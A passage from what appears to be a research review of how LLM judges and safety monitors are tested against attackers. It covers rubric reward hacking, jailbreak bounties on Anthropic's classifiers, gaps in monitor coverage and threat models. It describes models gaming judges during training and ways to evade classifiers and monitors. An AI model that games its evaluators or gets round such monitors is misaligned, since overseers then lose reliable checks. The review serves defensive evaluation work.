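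Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum dose". A judge marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the marked criteria's share of the total weight. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). They then checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, and did not use the panel's verdicts in training.

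With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly ticked, and by the end it rejected 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't cause this, because its whole curve would shift by a constant and wouldn't move apart from another judge's.

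The strong judge made far fewer such errors, and their share didn't grow. But the answers still got worse in other ways. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had changed as follows:

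| Aspect | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A model can get most of that reward by adding more facts and disclaimers, even if some facts are wrong. The evidence is limited because other language models rated "quality" and may share the judge's faults, and because the researchers trained only one model per setting.

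Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each problem, judged its own answers without seeing the solution, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate didn't inflate, so rewarding the judge's acceptance caused the inflation.

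This took very few queries. Each run scored 1,024 answers (two rounds of 128 questions with four answers each), and the only feedback was acceptance or rejection. Zhou also got a similar effect on programming problems without training, by generating 16 solutions and keeping one that the judge accepted. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real pass rate grew from 20 percentage points with one solution to 59 with 16, while the real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. A leaderboard entrant who can see scores could do the same.

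A panel of models from three different families, all of which had to accept an answer, still accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing worked better. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. A judge that solves the problem independently and demands an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so it should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers.

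Having the judge write its own answer first works only if the judge can do the task and the task has one right answer. A very small judge got worse at choosing programs when it had to answer first. The Arena-Hard template also has the judge write its own answer, but 96% of the attacks still succeeded against Mistral-7B on translation, where many different answers can be good. Zhou's main result also comes from a setting that deliberately prevented step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason, most of its answers were right and the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

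### Agreement with humans is not robustness

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters on a fixed set of outputs. High agreement is a good reason to trust the judge on similar outputs, but the test doesn't include an attacker, because nobody chose the outputs to fool the judge.

If a judge gives top marks to any answer containing a phrase that occurs in one ordinary answer in 100,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary answers has a 99% chance of never including the phrase. The judge might agree with human raters almost perfectly on that test, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can get top marks for any answer by adding it.

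Real judges show a similar gap between accuracy and robustness to attack. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% of medical criteria with the panel that stood in for human experts. The panel agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In RobustJudge, attacks on the same model succeeded 92.1% of the time, with an average manipulation of 0.26, more than twice GPT-5's. The tasks differed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the model's high agreement rate gave no indication of how vulnerable it was to attack.

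Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test, because they trained models on several judges and first measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 and 85.1. Models trained on the first version received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but only by deceiving it. Models trained on the second received high scores from their own judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A larger judge that gave scores without reasoning agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b, at 87.8, but models trained on it also scored high with their own judge and low with gpt-oss-120b.

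Low agreement is still a warning sign, because a judge that often errs on ordinary answers gives an attacker many errors to copy. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with the panel on only 76% to 83% of criteria, and training exploited about seven times as many errors in it as in the strong judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an attack on a model has produced a harmful answer. Earlier studies had reported that such judges agreed closely with humans. The researchers collected 6,642 human-labelled answers, most of them from attacks on four models, and found that four well-known judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection. For one judge and one target model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The judges would do better on all answers, because the collected answers include only those that another judge had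 already flagged as harmful. But published attack success rates are calculated from such flagged answers, and humans considered only 22% of the collected ones harmful.

The judges' errors also changed which attack looked best. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful, so it collects the judge's false alarms along with any real successes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, since on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

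## Red-teaming of monitors in deployment

Most of the attackers so far were programs or lists of prompts that researchers chose in advance. A company that has deployed a monitor in a real product can also pay people to attack it, which security researchers call red-teaming. In a bounty programme, the company sets a goal, such as getting its chatbot to answer a list of forbidden questions, and rewards anyone who reaches it. This tests the monitor together with all the software around it, against people who may think of attacks that nobody has published. How well the result applies to other attackers depends on who took part, what they could see and how much they could earn.

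### What a bounty programme samples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty that Anthropic used as a model for its later ones. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's answer as the model wrote it. Either classifier could block the exchange.

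The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. Participants had query access and a description of the system's architecture, but not its weights. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues point out that this is more feedback than a real novice would get, because a novice can't tell whether the model's instructions are correct.

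Time and money were more limited. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant, and they paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Someone who attacks AI systems for a living can probably earn more elsewhere, and someone who wants to use or sell a jailbreak has a reason to keep it private. The programme therefore sampled people who had query access, partial feedback and some spare time, and who found the reward worth pursuing.

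None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One seemed to, but the attacker had exploited a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

However, the system that participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of a bounty. The thousands of hours of human effort therefore tested a monitor that was impractical to deploy.

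### The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on systems that were practical for Anthropic to deploy. The work started from a weakness in the earlier design, in which the second classifier read the answer without the question. An answer such as "The second one, for about an hour" could be advice on baking or on something harmful, and the classifier would need the question to tell which.

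Their exchange classifier reads both:

1. Before the model answers, the classifier reads the prompt alone and can block it.
2. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

This needed no special training because the researchers reused their prompt classifier. But it took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now processed every answer.

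A two-stage cascade reduced the computation needed. A small first classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a second classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can have a low threshold because its false alarms only add some computation. It uses about a third as much computation as the second, so if the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. With a newer second classifier and more efficient software, the total came to less than a fifth of the computation used by the exchange classifier.

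As with Google DeepMind's combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an attack only has to get past the first stage. The researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. This is good evidence that the first stage will catch similar attacks, but weaker evidence that it will catch new kinds.

### The probe and the ensemble

In the final version, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, a linear probe replaces the first classifier. Like the probes for Gemini, it computes a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, but it uses every layer and scores the answer as well as the prompt. The researchers calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

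Training the probe was harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those openings high scores. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm, and weighted each position's error in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged score there. A position with a score of 2 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3, so a harmless opening has almost no influence. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

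When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls the second classifier and combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. The combination did better than either component alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. The probe and the classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers did, presumably because the probe reads the model's internal states while classifiers read text. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but not its confident misses.

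The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Some of the 500 were presumably real attempts to get forbidden information, so the false-positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. That rate will be higher for some users, though, and the researchers found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

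| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the improvement in refusals from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, their own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The clearest gain is in compute, which fell by a factor of about 40 compared with the exchange classifier.

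### High-risk vulnerabilities and universal jailbreaks

In these later bounties, participants had to get answers to eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of facts that an unguarded model usually includes. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points that an unguarded model's answer typically would.

Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight questions past this mark. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on nearly everything in a domain. Sharma and colleagues had defined it as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries, but the headline result from Cunningham and colleagues requires all eight answers. An attack that gets seven answers arguably meets the earlier definition, yet a report that nobody got all eight would still be true.

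The definition has had practical consequences. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and continued to say that nobody had found a universal one against Mythos. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how broadly a jailbreak adds capability, which is mostly what a count of questions answered measures, as well as how much capability it adds, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

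Even a high-risk vulnerability may be less useful than it sounds, because the tricks that get a request past a monitor often make the model worse at answering. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the earlier design with difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The grader is also a judge, and the most successful participants in the earlier bounty mainly exploited its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's.

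### Counting vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table's last column, which is not in their paper, gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
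| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. If we expect μ events, the probability of seeing exactly k is

Pr[k] = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

For the production system, k is 1. The upper limit is the value of μ at which the probability of seeing at most one event is 2.5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of seeing at least one event is 2.5%, which gives μ = 0.025. Dividing both by 198 thousand queries gives limits of 0.0001 and 0.028 events per thousand queries. The production system's true rate could therefore be higher than the best estimate for the earlier design.

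All four intervals overlap, but the systems could still differ, so it helps to compare two of them directly. The earlier design and the production system together had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities. If both were equally easy to break and the 14 fell at random among the queries, the production system would have at most one about 15% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the same calculation gives 25%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that low would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time. These comparisons give some evidence that the new designs are better than the old one, but very little about which new design is best.

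Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats queries as independent. A participant spends many hours on one idea, and each query builds on the previous reply. Thousands of failed queries may lead to one method that then works nearly every time. Participants in the production system's bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours, averaging about 114 queries an hour. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, or about 3,400 queries at that average pace.

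It may be more realistic to treat that bounty as about 58 efforts of 30 hours each. One success in 58 is compatible with a true success rate between almost zero and about 9% per effort. Participants also differ in skill. If three participants found all 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier design, the count depended mostly on whether those three signed up.

The number of queries is uncertain too. Some participants may have used their free access for other work, so the researchers counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This still includes all 10,000 queries from someone who had 600 refused, even if most of the rest were ordinary programming questions. Counting those ordinary questions makes a monitor's vulnerability rate look lower than it is.

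The rules also changed between bounties. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. More money and practice should lead to more discoveries, but someone with an attack that answered only six questions now had less reason to report it. We can't separate these effects from the quality of the monitors using the counts alone.

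Discovery times are also inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues note that the production system had the longest minimum time to a high-risk vulnerability, 30 hours. But that system had only one discovery, so its minimum is the time one person took. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break. For the exchange classifier, one of the two discoveries took 100 hours.

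### Better-equipped attackers

No participant in the bounty on the two-stage cascade found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't mention these experts having any extra access. The bounty's result therefore doesn't extend to better-equipped attackers with the same interface.

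This is the clearest evidence so far that "query access" does not fully describe an attacker. The experts and the participants could both send prompts and read the replies, but they differed in skill, persistence and whether they had software to send and revise prompts for them. A report should state these along with the access. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against strongly defended systems.

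Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the production system, either from the bounty or from outside it. They thank three outside organisations for red-teaming various versions of the system, but don't say how much effort went into testing the production version. The result would be more informative if they reported the outside experts' hours and tools alongside those of the bounty participants.

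### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

An operator ultimately wants to know whether a monitor makes serious harm unlikely enough, and can't tell this from a rate per thousand queries. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards and estimating how many people would keep trying that long. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK institute, wrote theirs for a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

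The company first measures the effort:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get useful answers. For each person, the company plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.
3. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The main team's accounts stay open, but every time the company would have banned someone, it adds this delay to their hours.
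4. The company combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

Testing bans separately makes sense because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for flaws in the monitor. It also measures how much bans slow an attacker, which many robustness claims leave vague. If a new identity takes three days to arrange and an attacker is banned ten times while developing a jailbreak, the bans add 30 days.

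The company then estimates the harm with an "uplift model":

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up. The company calculates R once with no AI assistant and once with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

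Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Say a novice with an unguarded assistant would make Q useful requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who has had r requests answered is equally likely to succeed with or without the safeguards, but getting those answers takes longer with the safeguards in place.

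In an example with invented numbers, fifty people a year make an attempt. Forty give up after 30 days and ten after 100 days. With an unguarded assistant, a person makes 2 useful requests a day, so 60 requests take 30 days. Getting the same 60 requests past safeguards adds 70 days. Someone who persists for 100 days with the guarded assistant therefore gets only as far as someone who spends 30 days with the unguarded one. At the same rate, someone who gives up on the guarded assistant after 30 days gets as far as they would in 9 days with the unguarded one.

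| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance after 100 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 10% | 1.80 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 2% | 0.28 |

The unguarded assistant adds 1.66 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.14, so the safeguards remove about 92% of the added risk. The company would multiply 0.14 by the damage per success and compare the result with the limit it had set in advance.

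Suppose that an expert publishes a jailbreak that cuts the 70 days to 5. In 100 days, a novice can then do what would take about 86 days with an unguarded assistant, so most of the protection is gone. Because novices can use whatever experts publish or sell, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, to search the internet for new jailbreaks, and to have a budget for buying them on black markets. A bounty could serve this purpose, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists continuous assessment of the company's safeguards among its aims.

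The proposal also says that red-team members should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and know at least as much about the safeguards. They should earn more for more successful attacks and own no shares in the company, since shareholders benefit when the model is released. The company should drop contractors who do much worse than the others. These requirements are meant to ensure that the red team needs less effort than a novice would, so that the risk estimate errs on the safe side.

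If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues made the safeguards fail completely, and risk took three months to exceed the limit because attempts take a long time. That result depends on their example numbers. A month would be much too slow for a harm that someone could cause with a few requests in a few days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

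The main advantage over a vulnerability count is that the result depends explicitly on the attacker's time, money and persistence, so critics can dispute each number. But many of the numbers are guesses, and nobody has good data on how many people attempt such things each year or when they give up. The risk model also assumes that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a company can choose each one to overstate the risk. Doing this for every assumption could lead the company to restrict an AI model that is actually safe. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several, for developers to adapt.

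### Traffic that the monitor doesn't read

Bounties and effort curves both measure a monitor only where it is switched on. If a monitor catches 95% of the harmful cases it reads but reads only 80% of the traffic, it catches 76% overall, and an attacker who can choose the unread route will always get through. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A bounty on the classifiers would not have revealed this gap, because participants used accounts where the classifiers were on.

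Finding such gaps requires access to the company's own systems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, with substantial access to internal information. The test found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), two evaluators with access to staff, the code and the monitor's prompts found gaps in coverage, and estimated that only 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring.

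## How published work states attacker access

To compare two published robustness claims, a reader must find out what attacker access each paper assumed. A literature review could save readers this work by listing what the attacker in each study can read, change and query. Two recent reviews, one of monitors and one of judges, contain no such list. Neither counts how many of its papers state the attacker's access, so the proportion is unknown.

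### A review of 45 guardrails

"Guardrail" is a common name for a monitor that screens a language model's prompts, answers or internal states. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies 45 guardrails by six properties, such as when the guardrail acts and whether it can explain its decisions. One property, "applicability", records the defender's access, meaning whether the guardrail needs to see inside the model it protects (white-box) or not (black-box). The paper's classification table has no column for the attacker's access.

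Wang and colleagues also tested nine guardrails, some in two versions, in front of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Their nine attack methods assume different access. Three use the same fixed prompts for every guardrail, three tailor prompts to the language model but not to the guardrail, and three adapt to the replies of the system they are attacking. The researchers explain these differences but compare the guardrails by their average over all nine methods. The table gives that average and the results of two adaptive methods for four of the guardrails. All figures are the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

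| Guardrail | Average of nine methods | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 49% | 91% |
| GuardReasoner (reads prompts) | 13.5% | 1% | 92% |
| WildGuard (reads prompts) | 14.3% | 0% | 96% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 36% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0% | 91% |

GuardReasoner had the best average but made no difference against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Gradient Cuff was the only guardrail of the nine that stopped many of those attacks, but was by far the worst of these four against LLM-Fuzzer, which had up to 200 queries. Calling an attacker "adaptive" is therefore not enough to predict which guardrail will do better. The comparison is rough because the guardrails had different false-positive rates. Gradient Cuff wrongly flagged 8.3% of ordinary requests in one test, more than any other guardrail, so part of its success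 against X-Teaming may come from a stricter threshold.

An overall leaderboard makes it even harder to see what attacker was assumed. It gives equal weight to delay, memory use, false alarms and two measures of security. Prompt Guard ranks first, although about 60% of attacks got past it, and the version of GuardReasoner in the table ranks last. This ranking might be useful to a company with very little computing power, but it would mislead one that expects patient attackers.

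### A review of judge security

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works on the security of judges and selected 45, of which 33 appeared in 2025. They preferred highly ranked journals and conferences, and accepted a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. In such a new field, this rule probably excluded relevant work by less established researchers.

Nine of the selected studies concern attacks on judges or attacks that use them. For each, the review's summary table lists the judge's role, the type of attack, the models, the measure of success and the main results, but not the attacker's access. The accompanying text often does describe it, and the differences are large:

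| What the attacker can do | Result |
|---|---|
| Submit one answer, prepared with the weights of an open model | The judge chose it 89% to 99% of the time on average |
| Edit the judge's written scoring criteria | Accuracy fell by up to 27.9% on questions of harmlessness |
| Place text on web pages that the judge's trainers later collect | Scores rose by 20% |
| Supply the judge's weights | Scores rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5 |

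The last two rows come from *BadJudge*, which compared attackers with increasing control over a judge's training. Another study distinguished attackers who write the text under evaluation from attackers who can change the judge's instructions, and found that the second group succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average. So some authors state the attacker's access, and even vary it, but reviewers lose this information when they condense the work into a table of success rates. The two studies measured different things, and the person who can edit the criteria is usually an employee or a supplier rather than a contestant. A reader who saw only the summary might miss this and conclude that editing the criteria is a weaker attack than submitting a prepared answer.

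Al Masoud and colleagues recommend formulating a threat model before choosing a judge, and they list the lack of standard evaluation methods as a limitation of the field. A table column for attacker access in the next review would help with both. The closest existing count of attacker access across papers, by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, covers only attacks on image classifiers.

### How adaptive testing became the standard

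Researchers studying image classifiers learned that stating the attacker's access isn't enough if the test doesn't use it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted and that were supposed to withstand attackers who knew everything about the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on an effect that better testing removed.

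The effect concerns gradients, which measure how much a classifier's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Standard attacks follow the gradient towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest ten. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack stops because it has no direction to follow. But a change of ten still alters the score, so images that fool the classifier may still exist and just be harder to find by following the gradient.

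Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tailored attacks to each of seven defences. They defeated six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the original papers had set for the attacker. Those papers had assumed a strong attacker but tested the defences with attacks that made poor use of the attacker's capabilities.

Carlini and Athalye also co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide that tells researchers to state a threat model and to test each defence with attacks designed for it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published language-model defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

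### The case for testing the worst case

Some researchers conclude from this history that a defence should face the strongest attacker anyone can reasonably imagine. They reason, following Kerckhoffs, that the designer can't control what an attacker will eventually learn. Staff change jobs, companies publish papers about their monitors, and copies leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A monitor that relied on those weights staying secret would have lost its protection, even though the monitor itself hadn't changed.

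An attacker may not even need a leak. In the study of prepared answers in the table above, the researchers prepared the same kind of attack on an open Llama model and then used it on commercial judges whose weights they didn't have. It succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. The fact that outsiders can't read GPT-4's weights is therefore not a reason to dismiss this as a white-box attack.

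Almost every ordinary classifier may fail a worst-case test, in which the attacker has a copy of the classifier and unlimited time. A test that every candidate fails doesn't help a company choose one, or show whether a cheap measure such as limiting queries would be worthwhile. The worst-case approach can also lead researchers to spend years on attacks that few people can carry out.

### What 271 practitioners reported

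*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence for the opposite view, that research usually gives attackers too much access. From April to July 2023, the researchers asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders could see and do. 32.8% said they let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Only 4.1% described the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, in which an outsider has the model and can choose its inputs.

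The survey also compared query limits with the number of queries that published black-box attacks need. It used an earlier review of 11 papers on such attacks.

| Queries open to outsiders | Attack papers that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
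| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but hardly any respondents set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or unlimited queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit, though. The last three rows add up to 24.1% of respondents, or 30% of those who answered the question. The research assumption is therefore too generous for most of these systems but realistic for a large minority.

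Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. Of 16 papers in another review, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data.

These figures count direct access, but some attackers can gain access indirectly. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 17.4% had collected more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker might have changed it beforehand. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by someone else. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate, even if the company correctly reports that outsiders can't see its fine-tuned version.

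The survey is also weaker evidence about chatbot monitors than its size suggests. The researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees and counted only the general public as outsiders, so the typical attacker on a commercial chatbot, a paying customer, would not count as an outsider. They also didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. More than half of the respondents' systems took inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, such as the columns of a spreadsheet, whereas a language-model monitor reads long conversations. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could describe only the channels they knew about, and that real threats may be greater.

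The researchers also found no significant correlation between how much access a company gave and its staff's knowledge of AI security. They suspect that business models or the type of application matter more. If so, a company that allows no queries today could allow unlimited ones next year because it decides to sell access to its model. This possibility weakens the case for relying on today's restrictions.

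Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that are easy to change. They are criticising attack research that depends on unlimited queries, since an operator can add a limit in an afternoon. The argument also applies to defenders, who should disclose when a robustness claim depends on a query limit, because an operator can remove it just as quickly.

### Testing the monitor and testing the system

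Grosse and colleagues also object that most research tests a model on its own, whereas companies run models inside larger systems. An attack that works on an isolated classifier may fail in a product that shortens every message, limits accounts or has a second monitor, in which case the isolated test exaggerates the danger.

Testing a guardrail alone can also exaggerate the protection it provides. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a guardrail called GradSafe flagged about 40% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. Someone who tested it alone might expect it to prevent about 40% of successful attacks. In front of Llama-3-8B, it reduced the number of successful attacks from 78 of the 1,000 prompts to 77. Nearly all the prompts it flagged must have been ones the model would have refused anyway.

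Multiplying the error rates of separate components can be just as misleading. Llama Guard let through 56.3% of the same 1,000 prompts. If its errors were independent of the model's, attacks on the combined system would succeed 4.4% of the time (0.563 × 7.8%). The measured rate was 6.2%, because the prompts that fooled the model were also more likely than the rest to fool the guardrail. The AI Security Institute recommends testing safeguards separately and then combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. That works only if evaluators also measure how often the same attack gets past several components.

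But testing only the whole system has a weakness too. If a chatbot withstands a month of attacks, the evaluator may not know whether the monitor stopped them or the model refused. The result then gives little indication of how well the monitor will stop attacks if the developer switches to a model that refuses less often.

Critics of worst-case testing are right that a company choosing between two monitors needs results for the attackers it expects, in the system it will run, but an attacker's access can also grow quickly without the company noticing, as advocates of the worst case point out. A bank could reasonably choose a monitor for its customer-service chatbot by testing each candidate against attackers who have a customer's access and can see a few hundred verdicts each. The bank should also test what would happen if the classifier leaked, because the result determines whether a leak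 calls for a routine update or for switching the chatbot off that day. For a guard model that anyone can download, the two tests are the same, since the expected attacker already has the weights.

### What official guidance asks for

The most specific public guidance on testing monitors comes from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It covers safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model, and sets out five steps for developers:

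1. State what the safeguards have to achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other two kinds working over time.
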